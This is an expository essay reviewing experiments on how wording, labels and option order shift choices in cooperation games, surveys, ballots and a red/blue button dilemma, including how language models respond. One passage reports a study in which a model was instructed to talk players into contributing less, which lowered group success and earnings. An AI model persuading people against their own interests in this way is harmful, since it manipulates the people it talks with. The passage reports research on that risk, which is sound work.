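In their most direct test, Mollerstrom and colleagues had the players move in turn. The second player chose a response to cooperation and a response to defection, so they didn't have to guess what the first player would do. If a name changes how much people value cooperation, second players should return cooperation more often in the Community Game. Among 272 students, the name did not significantly change either player's choices. The researchers concluded that names change people's beliefs about each other rather than their preferences.

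The experiment was too small to settle the matter. About 68 people played each role under each name, which gives a margin of error of up to 17 points. When students at the same school moved simultaneously two years earlier, the name shifted cooperation by 14 points, from 20.7% to 34.6%, an effect the new experiment could easily have missed. The financial crisis also came between the two experiments and may have changed how students felt about stock markets. Mollerstrom and colleagues wanted to see both versions compared in a single study.

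Games with only one decision-maker provide some support for their conclusion. In a dictator game, one person divides a sum of money and the recipient has to accept the result. *Do People Care about Social Context?* (Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2011) reports that labels had little effect on how much people gave in this game.

*Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports that players in a repeated game with sequential moves contributed more when it was named "Wall Street" than when it was named "Community". The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players believed about each other. If names work through beliefs, "Community" need not always lead to higher contributions, because people may associate it with neighbours who never do their share. But the statistical control doesn't prove that names work this way, because a name that makes someone keener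 to cooperate may also make them assume that others are keener. The belief would then be a by-product of the changed preference.

The Zurich experiment measured preferences and beliefs separately. Its 188 students played in groups of four. Each student received 20 points and could put any number into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. They called the game the Community Game, the Wall Street Game, the Environment Game or just the Game. When students played once, they contributed an average of 10.5 to 11.9 points under each of the four names, and their guesses about others' contributions hardly differed between names.

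When the students played ten more rounds with changing partners, they contributed an average of 11.2 points in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game. They expected others to contribute 11.9 and 9.0. The names made no significant difference in the first of these rounds, so much of the gap came from how players responded to what they saw. Each name had only two sessions, and players mixed within a session, so a few uncooperative people could have lowered contributions throughout their session. The single-round result is more relevant to a vote that happens only once. It showed no effect, but with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

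If names work by changing what players expect of each other, the Stockholm result supports the argument for pressing PEACE, because players who expected more cooperation in the Community Game would have been right.

### What players think others expect of them

Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt (2006) suggest in *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice* that a game's description may also change what players think others expect of them. They imagine a dictator game over $1,000 called either "let's split a grand" or "the German tipping game". The recipient can't do anything in either case, but a dictator who hates to disappoint people may give half under the first name and small change under the second, because the recipient seems to expect less.

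Their own experiment tested this idea on 255 people in Bonn, mostly undergraduates. Each member of a group of three received 20 units of money and decided how many to put into a project. A unit in the project paid half a unit to every member, so contributing it cost the giver half a unit overall. Dufwenberg and colleagues describe the payoff of a player who contributes a as

20 − a + ½ × (total contributions) − γ × max(0, e − a),

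where e is what the player thinks the others expect and γ measures the guilt of falling short by one unit. When γ is below ½, guilt is cheaper than giving, so the player contributes nothing. When γ is above ½, the player contributes exactly e. A wording that raises e then raises the contribution, even if the player's view of what the others will do stays the same.

Half of the instructions called the game "the experiment" and half called it "the community experiment". The community name lowered contributions, what people expected others to contribute (from 6.6 units to 5.3 on average), and what they thought others expected of them. Dufwenberg and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that "community" had different associations for their participants than for American students. Mollerstrom and colleagues mention that these participants had a poor opinion of their own community.

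Among people who gave something, those who thought others expected more of them contributed more, as the guilt theory predicts. However, people stated their beliefs after choosing. Someone who had just contributed 15 units may have assumed that this was normal and that everyone expected it, so the correlation doesn't show that expectations caused the giving.

The theory suggests that guilt, which the rule with v leaves out, may affect how people answer the two-button question. A voter who imagines frightened relatives counting on a blue majority may feel guilty about pressing red, even in secret and even if the vote is very unlikely to matter. "Everyone survives" may bring those relatives to mind more readily than "you live" does. No experiment has measured what voters think others expect of them under either wording, and the Bonn results are a reason not to assume that communal language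 always raises such expectations.

### Giving and taking

Players deciding whether to contribute to a common pot can be told that contributing benefits the others or that keeping the money deprives them of that benefit. In 1995 the economist James Andreoni gave groups of five a ten-round public goods game with instructions that stressed one or the other. The positive instructions explained that investing in the group's account made the other members better off, while the negative ones explained that investing in one's own account made the others worse off. The payoffs were identical, but people contributed about 34% of their money after the positive instructions and 16% after the negative ones.

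Andreoni suggested that the pleasure of doing good is a stronger motive here than the discomfort of doing harm. Many people would have predicted the opposite result, since harming someone usually seems worse than failing to help them. Later experiments have mostly found a difference in the same direction. Jennifer Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of public goods experiments also found higher contributions with positive framing.

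The Bonn experiment included a version of this comparison, in which some groups began with 60 units already in the project and each member could take out up to 20. Leaving all 20 in had the same result as contributing 20 in the giving version. People expected others to contribute an average of 7.5 units when the instructions were about giving, but to leave only 4.8 when the instructions were about taking. The effect on actual contributions was smaller and not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The median contribution was 4.5 units with the giving instructions and the neutral name, and zero in each of the other three versions.

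In *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz found that describing the choice as giving or taking changed both choices and beliefs in the prisoner's dilemma but made no difference in the dictator game. This resembles the results for names. Descriptions seem to have more influence when people have to guess what someone else will do.

The two-button question could be framed as giving, where each blue press brings the group closer to saving everyone, or as taking, where each red press makes it harder to save the people who pressed blue. If Andreoni's result carried over, more people would press blue under the giving frame. Defenders of blue might therefore persuade more voters by stressing that a blue press can help save everyone than by accusing red pressers of killing people.

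The payoffs differ enough to make this uncertain. In a public goods game, every unit contributed helps the others, so the instructions are true of each decision. Pressing blue helps someone only if that press changes the outcome, and telling a voter that pressing blue saves people would leave out that condition.

### Moral labels when nobody else chooses

Some labels change choices even when people don't have to guess what others will do. Tappin and Capraro (2018), in *Doing good vs. avoiding bad in prosocial choice*, asked people recruited online to choose between two ways of paying themselves and two strangers. The equal option gave all three 13 cents each. The efficient option gave the chooser and one stranger 13 cents each and the other stranger 23 cents. The chooser earned the same either way, and the strangers made no decisions.

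The researchers attached a moral label to one option and left the other without one.

| What the label favoured | Label praising the favoured option | Label criticising the other option | Chose the efficient option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving more in total | "be generous" | "be ungenerous" | 69% |
| Equal payments | "be fair" | "be unfair" | 40% |

Each of the 784 people in the analysis saw only one of the four labels. Praise and criticism worked about equally well. The labelled option was always called Option 1, so praise favoured Option 1 and criticism favoured Option 2. The numbering therefore can't explain the overall difference of 29 points.

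This is evidence against the view that labels work only through expectations about other people's choices. It may still be consistent with the null results for names in the dictator game. With a name such as "Community Game", players have to decide for themselves which option suits a community, while the label "be generous" describes choosing that option as generous. The choice was also easy to influence, since there was a moral case for each option and neither cost the chooser anything.

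A voter who is certain that blue will win is in a similar position, because both buttons are equally safe for them. A word such as PEACE or KILL could easily decide which one they press. A voter who thinks blue might lose has to weigh the label against their life, and we can learn little about that choice from an experiment about ten cents for a stranger. The labels in this experiment were also attached to individual options, like PEACE and KILL, so the experiment is closer to the mad scientist's buttons than to a change in wording between "you" and "everyone".

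### Labels in games of matching

Players who want to match each other's choices can use a label to do so, even if they don't care what it means. Dufwenberg and colleagues illustrate this with two Stag Hunts that differ only in name. In both games, two players earn 9 each if both choose the risky option and 7 each if both choose the cautious one. If their choices differ, the cautious player earns 8 and the other earns nothing. The risky option is better for a player who is more than 7/8 sure that the other will choose it. Both players might be that confident if the game is called "let's get 9", but both might choose the cautious option if it is called "let's get 7".

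These two games are a thought experiment, but other researchers have measured how well labels work in simpler games. In the study where participants often matched on car manufacturers, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) also asked them to write down a colour. Of the 88 people who had no reason to match anyone, 39% wrote blue, the most common answer. Of the 90 trying to match an unknown partner, 59% wrote red. The people trying to match seem to have looked for the colour that others would look for, rather than simply writing their favourite.

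There was less room for improvement when only two answers were possible. When asked to choose heads or tails, 76% of people with no reason to match wrote heads, as did 87% of those trying to match. Two people picked at random from the second group would match about 77% of the time, compared with 50% if both had tossed a coin.

Blue won easily in YouGov's survey on the two-button question, and the matching results don't show that red is its natural focal point. The people who wrote red had only the labels to guide them, whereas the buttons come with rules. Matching games also have no safe option, unlike the two-button question.

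Labels are much less effective at helping players coordinate when the players want different things. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) asked pairs to match on one of two Chicago skyscrapers, the famous Sears Tower or the less famous AT&T Building. When a match on either building paid each player $100, 90% chose the Sears Tower, which implies a match 82% of the time. The researchers then made a match on one building pay $101 to one player and $100 to the other, and reversed the amounts for the other building. The one-dollar difference made players think about who would give way, and only about 60% chose the Sears Tower. The implied rate of matching fell to 52%, hardly better than chance.

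The two-button question has no such conflict, because every voter does equally well whether everyone presses red or a majority presses blue. In that respect it resembles the version with equal prizes, where labels worked well. But the buttons differ in risk, because a voter who follows a label to blue may die if too few others do the same. Crawford and colleagues did not test how well labels work when one answer is safer than the other.

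### Games that need everyone

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990) studied how people handle that kind of risk, though they changed payoffs and group sizes rather than wording. Their players formed groups of 14 to 16, and each player picked a whole number from 1 to 7. In dollars, a player earned

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number in the group) − 0.10 × (own number).

Each player earned $1.30 if everyone picked 7 and $0.70 if everyone picked 1. But a player who picked 7 earned only $0.10 if even one other player picked 1. Picking 1 guaranteed $0.70.

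In the opening round, 33 of the 107 players picked 7 and only two picked 1, the secure choice. But in a large group somebody nearly always picks a low number, and players adjusted after seeing the lowest number each round. By the tenth round, 72% had moved to 1, and every group had ended up in the worst of its possible equilibria. When people played in fixed pairs instead, most pairs reached 7.

Blue would be in the same position if it needed every vote instead of a majority. In a 1991 experiment by the same researchers, payoffs depended on the group's middle choice instead of its lowest, and groups mostly stayed close to where they had started. This rule is closer to a majority vote, so the result suggests that a group that began with a comfortable blue majority would not necessarily drift to red.

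The comparison has limits in both directions. Unlike blue pressers, players who picked 7 had a selfish reason to take the risk, because they could nearly double their earnings. But only the opening round resembles a single vote, and hardly anyone made the secure choice in that round.

In another version of the game, the researchers removed the cost of picking a high number, so 7 weakly dominated every other number, as red does blue. Although the 91 players had already played ten rounds with the original payoffs, 16% of them did not pick 7 at first. Five rounds later, 4% still did not. If each player has a 96% chance of picking the dominant number, a group of 15 will be unanimous only about half the time. A plan for everyone to press red could fall short of unanimity in the same way, though in the number game a single stray choice cost the whole group money.

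### Persuasive messages in a collective risk game

Climate researchers often use a game in which a group has to raise enough money to prevent a disaster. *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, June 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,283 people played such a game, usually in groups of five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and contributed some of them to preventing a flood. If the group contributed an average of at least 6 tokens per player, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost everything.

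Some groups played the game without interruption. In others, players made a first choice, then either read a fixed text in favour of contributing or had a live conversation with a language model, and could then change their choice. The researchers instructed the model to push for higher contributions in some groups and lower ones in others. Half of the models also adapted their arguments to the player's answers in a test of concern for other people's payoffs.

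| Message | Rounds in which the group reached the threshold, out of five | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Fixed text, contribute more | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| AI, contribute more | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| AI, contribute more, adapted to the player | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| AI, contribute less | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
| AI, contribute less, adapted to the player | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

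The AI's arguments for contributing more helped mainly in the first round or two, while its arguments for contributing less had an effect throughout. Møller and colleagues see this as a sign that selfish behaviour is easier to entrench. Part of the difference may come from the size of the suggested changes, since the selfish arguments were typically for cutting a contribution by two or three tokens and the cooperative ones for adding about one. Groups without a message also already succeeded 75% of the time, which left more room for results to get worse than to get better.

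The game has a threshold, like the two-button question, but no safe option, because a player who contributes nothing will still probably lose everything if the group falls short. Everybody also does better if the group succeeds, since each player keeps 4 tokens if all contribute 6, but can expect only 0.2 × 10 = 2 if all contribute nothing. As the bonuses show, people who took the selfish advice helped make themselves poorer. Advice to press red might be more persuasive in the button question, because someone who takes it gives up nothing and is certain to survive.

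The models also argued, answered objections and recommended amounts, so the experiment tested campaigning rather than the effect of equivalent wordings. It is closer to the dispute over whether to talk people out of pressing PEACE.

The effect of the threshold carries over more directly to Urban's poll. The adapted selfish messages lowered the average contribution by only 14%, but success fell from 75% of rounds to 41% because most groups had been just above the threshold. Urban's poll was not far above its threshold either. If a different wording had lowered blue's share by eight points, almost half of the voters would have died.

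## Experiments on the order of options

Changing the order of a question's options usually moves answers less than the best-known changes of name or story. In surveys and elections with two options, order typically shifts results by one to three points, and often not at all. A shift that small can still decide a vote with a threshold. It is also easy to introduce by accident, because anyone who rewrites the two-button question has to put one option first.

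### Four kinds of order

A survey can vary the order in which it lists the answers, names the buttons in the text and states the conditional clauses of the rules. It may also ask other questions before the one about the buttons. Urban's text names red first but begins its rules with the case of a blue majority, so it isn't obvious which option should benefit from being first.

Researchers have mostly studied the order of answers in a list and the order of questions. Kalton and Schuman cover both in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, a review presented to the Royal Statistical Society in 1981. *Effects of Stem and Response Order on Response Patterns in Satisfaction Ratings* points out that research on answer lists had largely ignored the order in which the question itself names the options, and tests the two orders together in self-administered surveys.

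Question order can have a large effect on answers. In 1980 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated a Cold War experiment, asking Americans whether the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them send home the news as they saw it. About 55% agreed when this question came first, and about 75% agreed when it followed a question about whether a Communist country should admit American reporters. People who had just supported access for American reporters apparently felt they should offer the same in return.

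Someone who has just refused to enter the blender might then press red to be consistent. If a survey gave the same people both versions, its results would mix this wish for consistency with any framing effect, so only each person's first answer would give a clean comparison.

### How order affects answers

The simplest explanation is that people stop at the first option that seems good enough instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon called this "satisficing". A reader who wants nobody to die may choose blue on reaching the words "everyone survives". If the text began with red's guarantee, a reader who mainly wants to live might stop there and choose red.

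People also tend to look for reasons to choose an option rather than reasons to reject it, and they think less about each new option as they tire. When people read the options on a page, this favours the first option, which survey researchers call a primacy effect. When an interviewer reads the options aloud, the second option interrupts any thinking about the first, and the last is still fresh in memory when the person answers, so the last option is favoured (a recency effect).

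The last option on a page can also have the advantage. In *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, Miller and Krosnick (1998) argue that voters who can think only of reasons to reject the candidates will come up with most of those reasons against the first name listed. There is an obvious objection to each button, so the direction of an order effect is hard to predict.

An early statement can also change how people read a later one by giving them something to compare it with. Urban's second rule sounds like a loss after "everyone survives". With the rules reversed, readers would first learn that only red pressers survive if blue falls short, and a blue majority would then sound like a rescue. This may be the most important way that clause order affects choices, but experiments with answer lists and ballots can't test it.

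### Options people hear and options they read

The largest body of evidence on two-option questions comes from telephone surveys. In *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007) analysed 548 experiments from Gallup surveys between 1995 and 2000. In each experiment, about half of the respondents heard the options in one order and the rest heard them in reverse. On average, an option did 2.19 points better when it came last than when it came first. This advantage for the last option, called a recency effect, was statistically significant in 19.2% of the experiments, while 1.8% had a significant advantage for the first option, called a primacy effect.

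The average experiment had 853 respondents, so the difference between the two orders had a standard error of about 3.4 points. A two-point effect would usually not be statistically significant in a single experiment of that size.

Options gained more from coming last among less educated people. The average gain was 2.9 points among people who had not finished high school, 2.6 among those who had finished it but not gone to college, and 0.6 among people with at least some college. Longer words and sentences increased the effect in the two less educated groups but hardly at all in the third.

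In 1999 the psychologist Bärbel Knäuper reported that older people were more sensitive to the order of options in Schuman and Presser's experiments from the 1970s. Holbrook and colleagues found no such age difference in the Gallup data. They suspect that education explains the earlier result, because older Americans in the 1970s had less schooling than younger ones, and this gap had narrowed by the 1990s.

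Order effects were about 1.9 points larger for options that were complete sentences than for one-word options. "Red" and "blue" are single words, but the individual wording attaches a whole sentence to each button. If people heard the question over the telephone, order might matter more under the individual wording than under the collective one. It might also matter more late in a survey, since the recency effect grew by about 0.03 points with each question asked beforehand, or about 1.5 points after 50.

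When people read the options themselves, the first ones are usually chosen more often, as *Response order effects in the Youth Tobacco Survey* notes in its summary of earlier research. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin published an example in 1987. The General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, had shown people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were most desirable in a child. Of the people who saw "has good manners" at the top of the card, 26.4% chose it, compared with 10.1% of those who saw it at the bottom. The share choosing "is honest" fell from 65.7% to 48.4% when that quality moved from third place to eleventh.

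An option's position had more effect on people with less education and smaller vocabularies, which fits the idea that they stopped early because the task was harder for them. The two groups of respondents differed somewhat in education, but Krosnick and Alwin thought this probably made the effect look smaller than it was.

Effects of 16 or 17 points are unlikely with two buttons, because stopping at the first button saves much less effort than stopping halfway through a comparison of 13 qualities, most of them attractive. But a reader who skips the second rule may miss half of the problem.

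### Order on the ballot

Elections provide evidence on order effects when people read two options and their choice has real consequences. Some American states vary the order of candidates' names from place to place, so researchers can compare how the same candidate does in different positions.

Miller and Krosnick studied 118 races from the 1992 elections in Ohio's three largest counties. Officials went down a list of voting precincts and gave each one the next order of candidates' names in a rotation. This was not strictly random, but the groups of precincts with different orders were similar in turnout and, in the county with suitable census data, in income, education and other characteristics.

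Order had a statistically significant effect in 57 of the races (48%), and it nearly always helped the candidate listed first. In two-candidate races, the significant gains from being first averaged 2.74 points. That average overstates the usual effect because it excludes races without a significant difference. Combining the published averages for all 96 two-candidate races gives a gain of about 1.5 points.

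Order mattered more when the ballot did not show the candidates' parties and when newspapers had written little about the race. In the presidential race, George H. W. Bush's and Bill Clinton's vote shares each differed by no more than about half a percentage point between first and last place on the ballot. Four of the 118 races would have had a different winner if every precinct had used whichever order favoured the loser.

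Since 1975, California officials have drawn the letters of the alphabet at random to decide the order of candidates for statewide office. This order is used in the first of the state's 80 assembly districts, and the name at the top then moves to the bottom in each successive district. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) used this lottery to study 473 candidates between 1978 and 2002. The table shows how many percentage points candidates gained from being listed first rather than anywhere else on the ballot, with standard errors in brackets.

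| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 (0.46) | 1.89 (0.32) |
| Republicans | −0.06 (0.53) | 2.16 (0.46) |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 (0.30) | 3.44 (0.78) |

Party labels help voters choose in a general election but not in a primary, where the main rivals belong to the same party. This probably explains why the order of names on the ballot had no detectable effect on Democratic and Republican candidates in general elections. In primaries, Ho and Imai estimate that ballot order could have changed the winner in up to 12% of races.

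Studies can easily exaggerate the effect of ballot order. Krosnick, Miller and Michael Tichy reported that George W. Bush did more than nine points better in California in 2000 where he was first on the ballot than where he was last. But the districts where he was first already had more registered Republicans before the election. The lottery takes place only once per election, and the order then rotates across districts, so candidates can by chance be listed first in districts that already favor them. When Ho and Imai used every district, comparing first place with all the other positions, the gain fell to about one point and was no longer significant.

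Studies in other states also found an advantage for candidates at the top of the ballot. *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes* (Koppell and Steen) found that in 71 of 79 contests in New York City's 1998 Democratic primary, candidates did better when listed first than in any other position. In seven of those 71 contests, the advantage was larger than the winner's margin. *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* (MacInnis, Miller and colleagues, 2021) also found an advantage for candidates at the top.

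People who find the choice of button obvious are like voters who know which party they support, so the order of the options should have little influence on them. In the red-and-blue half of YouGov's survey, which kept the same order throughout, 17% of people were not sure. They are more like voters in an obscure race. If order affected only them, it would have to change the choice of more than one in six of them to move the total by three points.

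### First place as a focal point

The order of a list can also help people who are trying to match each other's choices. If two strangers must pick the same item and have nothing else to go on, each can choose the first one because the other is likely to think of it too. In a Dutch experiment, 100 students chose either for themselves or to match someone else, and those trying to match relied more on an item's position.

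Some of the earlier results on matching may have depended on order as well. Many people wrote 1 when asked to name the same number as everyone else, and 1 is where counting starts. Heads also comes first in the phrase "heads or tails". Those experiments did not vary the order, so they can't show how much order contributed to the agreement. Language models can also use order as a clue, and in *GT-HarmBench* (2026) one model gave it as a reason for choosing the first option.

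Elections with three candidates give voters a stronger reason to look for such a clue. Suppose 30% of voters favour Adams, 30% favour the similar Brown and 40% favour Clark, whom everyone else dislikes. Clark wins if people vote for their favourite. To prevent this, more than a third of Adams's supporters have to switch to Brown, or the reverse, and both groups need to agree on which of the two to support.

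In *An Experiment on Coordination in Multi-Candidate Elections*, Forsythe, Myerson and colleagues (1993) tested elections with this structure. Polls before the vote significantly reduced how often the candidate in Clark's position won. The winner was usually whichever of the two similar candidates came first on the poll and the ballot. When the same voters voted in a series of identical elections with polls, these two candidates often took turns winning.

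The voters had a reason to coordinate, because splitting their votes would give all of them a result they disliked. People in the two-button question lack that reason, but which button is listed first may still matter to someone who cares about the others and wants to know which button they will press.

A small change in expectations would directly change few people's choices. If blue's position raises the share you expect to press blue from 50% to 53%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the cutoff for pressing blue in the rule with v falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Only someone who would die to save five strangers but not four should switch. As in the experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, a published poll might add to the effect by showing everyone that blue has a small lead.

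This clue works only if people know that others see the same order. If each screen shuffled the buttons and everyone knew it, seeing an option first would not help anyone predict how others would vote. Any remaining order effect would have to come from how people read or remember the question.

### A small shift at the threshold

Suppose that 48.5% of people press blue when red comes first and 51.5% when blue comes first. In most surveys, this three-point difference would be a minor problem. Here, if red comes first, everyone who pressed blue dies, which is 3.88 billion people in a world of 8 billion, while nobody dies if blue comes first.

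The same shift has no effect on deaths if it raises blue from 58% to 61%, but it increases deaths by 3% of the population if it raises blue from 40% to 43%. Putting blue first is therefore not always safer, even if the only aim is to reduce deaths.

The table shows the average result of a three-point shift towards blue, using the same bell-shaped beliefs as before, with a standard deviation of 10 points.

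| Blue share expected before the shift | Chance that the shift takes blue past half | Average change in deaths, as a share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6% | −2.7 points |
| 50% | 12% | −4.6 points |
| 40% | 8% | −1.8 points |
| 30% | 2% | +1.8 points |

Even when blue is at its most vulnerable, the shift changes the result only about one time in eight. It still reduces average deaths because the few cases where it saves nearly half the population outweigh the many where it adds a few deaths. At an expected blue share of 30%, the shift saves people too rarely to make up for the deaths it adds.

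Rotating the order, as Ohio does, would remove the advantage but not the danger. If half of the voters saw red first and half saw blue first, blue would get 50% on average in the example above, and whether billions of people died would depend on chance.

### A design that would isolate order

An experiment on the two-button question could vary each kind of order separately. Half of the participants would see red at the top of the answer list, and half would see blue. The opening sentence would name either red or blue first, independently of the list order. The red-first version would read, "Everyone in the world must press a red button or a blue button, and the same rules apply to everyone." The rules would then appear in one of four forms.

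| Wording | Rules in one order | Rules in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Collective | If more than half press blue, everyone lives. If half or fewer press blue, everyone who pressed red lives and everyone who pressed blue dies. | If half or fewer press blue, everyone who pressed red lives and everyone who pressed blue dies. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. |
| Individual | If you press red, you live. If you press blue, you live if more than half press blue and die if half or fewer do. | If you press blue, you live if more than half press blue and die if half or fewer do. If you press red, you live. |

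Each text states every outcome, including a tie. The collective rules don't contain the word "otherwise", so reversing them changes only their order. Two answer lists, two opening sentences and four sets of rules make 16 versions, and each participant would see one at random.

Clause order determines which result of the vote comes first in the collective version and which button comes first in the individual version, so the analysis should estimate its effect separately for each wording before combining anything. The individual rule for blue also puts "you live" before "die", and reversing that order too would add another comparison.

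Every main comparison uses all 16 versions. For example, researchers would measure the effect of the order of the answer list by comparing the eight versions that list red first with the eight that list blue first. With about 8,700 participants, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point effect. If the sample needed weights as uneven as YouGov's, the experiment would need almost 16,000 people, about 14 times as many as YouGov surveyed.

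Testing whether order matters more under one wording than the other requires a larger sample. Detecting a three-point difference between two order effects takes about four times as many people as detecting a single three-point effect, or 35,000 before weighting. The 16 versions also allow 15 comparisons and combinations, so there would be a good chance of at least one significant result even if order and wording had no effect. The researchers should decide in advance which comparisons matter most.

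The survey should ask the button question first and include education among the later questions, because the telephone experiments found large differences between groups. A second experiment could test whether first place acts as a focal point. Researchers would truthfully tell some groups of participants that everyone in their group sees the buttons in the same order, and tell other groups that a computer shuffles the buttons for each person. If the top button was chosen more often only in the groups with a shared order, people would be using its position to predict one another's choices.

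## How language models respond to individual and collective wording

In March 2026, Wang and Zhang reported a direct comparison of individual and collective wording, which surveys lack, in 82 language models from 11 families. Language models are the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Each model answered each text 20 times, each time in a new session. The models chose the threshold option in 4.3% of trials under the individual wording and 68.8% under the collective wording. This gap of 64.5 percentage points is almost twice the effect of the game's name in the Wall Street Game experiment.

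| Family | Models | Threshold option, individual wording | Threshold option, collective wording | Change, in points | No clear choice, individual / collective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3 | 0% | 100% | +100 | 2% / 0% |
| Llama | 7 | 0% | 85% | +85 | 0% / 0% |
| Doubao | 4 | 0% | 84% | +84 | 0% / 0% |
| Kimi | 3 | 0% | 80% | +80 | 15% / 18% |
| Claude | 14 | 0% | 71% | +71 | 25% / 29% |
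| Qwen | 15 | 5% | 71% | +66 | 0% / 0% |
| Grok | 3 | 3% | 68% | +65 | 0% / 0% |
| GPT | 18 | 9% | 71% | +62 | 2% / 9% |
| GLM | 8 | 4% | 46% | +42 | 1% / 21% |
| Gemini | 4 | 0% | 38% | +38 | 14% / 13% |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 25% | 35% | +10 | 0% / 0% |

The last column counts refusals and other replies that did not clearly pick an option, 98 under the individual wording and 166 under the collective one. These replies are too few to explain the gap, which would still be 59 points if all 98 had been votes for the threshold option and all 166 had been votes for the safe one. They do affect the comparison between model families. Among replies that clearly picked an option, the Claude models reversed as completely as the Mistral models did, choosing the safe option all 210 times under the individual wording and the threshold option all 200 times under the collective wording.

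### What differed between the two texts

Wang and Zhang attribute the gap to framing, but their texts differ in more than whether they describe outcomes for the individual or the group. The individual text omits the good outcome of B, and the collective text doesn't state that people who choose A, the safe option, survive if A wins.

The two texts also present good and bad outcomes in opposite orders. The individual text starts with "you will survive" and ends its rules with "you will die", while the collective text starts with the deaths of people who chose B and ends with everyone surviving. In both texts, the last outcome favours the option that most models picked. The collective text also omits the individual text's opening statement that every living human must choose, and the two texts treat a tie differently.

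Scope, order and completeness therefore changed together, and the 64.5 points could come from any of them or from a combination. Both texts also include the words "the voting results of all people will be announced", which might mean that everyone will learn how everyone else voted. Urban's vote is private, so even the collective text differs slightly from his question.

Wang and Zhang also hypothesise that models respond more strongly to framing when they can't communicate. All of their models worked alone, so the experiment can't show whether communication would weaken the response.

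### Twenty answers from each model

The study contains 3,280 responses but far fewer independent pieces of evidence. Wang and Zhang set the models' temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each word, to 0.1. If a model that answers with a single letter has a 60% chance of writing A and a 40% chance of writing B at the ordinary setting of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the odds to the tenth power. Odds of 1.5 to 1 become about 58 to 1, and the model writes A 98% of the time. Twenty answers would then be nearly identical, making a slight preference look like near certainty. The calculation is less direct for models that reason first, because temperature affects every word of the reasoning.

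The gap between the wordings remains large even if each family counts as a single observation, with an average change of 64 points and a margin of error of about 17. The ranking of families is much less certain. DeepSeek's three models chose B 15 times out of 60 under one wording and 21 times under the other, and a single model leaning towards B could have produced almost all of those choices. Wang and Zhang also sent all their requests through a third-party relay, so the results depend on whether that service passed each text unchanged to the right model.

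Researchers can read some models' answer probabilities directly instead of asking the same question repeatedly. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings* (Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts, 2026) used these probabilities to study seven models in two games. In one, four players each contribute up to 30 tokens and lose their contributions if the total falls below 60. The researchers suggested a contribution and varied the sentence that introduced it. A neutral sentence raised the probability of the suggested number by 41 percentage points on average, but a sentence inviting the model to "select whatever number you prefer" raised it by only 15.

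Individual models changed more than the average across models. In the other game, about taking tokens from a shared resource, Qwen3.5-9B had a 90% chance of following a suggestion to take 26 tokens when the prompt used one sentence, and practically no chance when it used another. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that a result from a single prompt is specific to that combination of prompt and model. By the same reasoning, 4.3% and 68.8% are results for two particular texts, and another individual wording might give a figure quite different from 4.3%.

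Models can also react to changes that don't affect the wording. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same number changed cooperation rates, often in opposite directions for different models.

### First place and the letter A

In both of Wang and Zhang's texts, the safe option was labelled A and mentioned first. A constant preference for A would lower the threshold option's share under both wordings. That preference can't explain the gap between the wordings by itself, but it could make either percentage misleading.

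Researchers disagree about whether these preferences depend on an option's letter or its position. *GYROval* (2026) describes one study that found a bias towards the letter A in 43 models, even with the options in random order, and other work that found a bias towards the last option. In a two-option task in *PerSo* (2026), 12 of 15 models picked the first option between 45% and 58% of the time. The other three, Gemma-27B and two DeepSeek models, picked the second 60% to 65.5% of the time. A similar bias might partly explain why DeepSeek models chose B more often than any other model family under the individual wording.

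These biases are small next to 64.5 points, but they vary with the question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas, varying the order of the answers, their labels and the phrasing of the question. With reasoning off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 21 points less likely to choose a course of action when the answer for it came first, and 70 points less likely when choosing it meant answering "yes" instead of "no". The Gemini models leaned towards the first answer in the same test, though the direction could change with other labels.

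Huang found that such biases almost disappeared when a model strongly favoured one course of action and were largest when it was nearly undecided. So a letter could change the answer of a model that is nearly undecided about the buttons.

*GYROval* reports that asking a model to reason, or telling it that the order is random, does not remove the bias. Swapping the options and averaging the results removes it but requires twice as many prompts. Huang also had the models answer in their own words, without labels, and used two other models to record each decision. Both of these found a clear decision in 97.5% of the answers, and they agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored.

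Separating the features that Wang and Zhang changed together could take fewer model answers than they collected. The 16-version design described earlier for people would have 32 versions if researchers also swapped the letters. One answer per version from each of 82 models would make 2,624 answers.

### Polls of models on Urban's wording

The AI company Opper runs a website that puts one question to a panel of models and publishes each model's vote and explanation. Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll* has included several versions of the button question.

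| Question | Votes | For the threshold option |
|---|---|---|
| Urban's question with slightly different opening words | 49 | 25 |
| Urban's question | 39 | 20 |
| Urban's question, red listed first | 4 | 2 |
| Urban's question, blue listed first | 4 | 1 |
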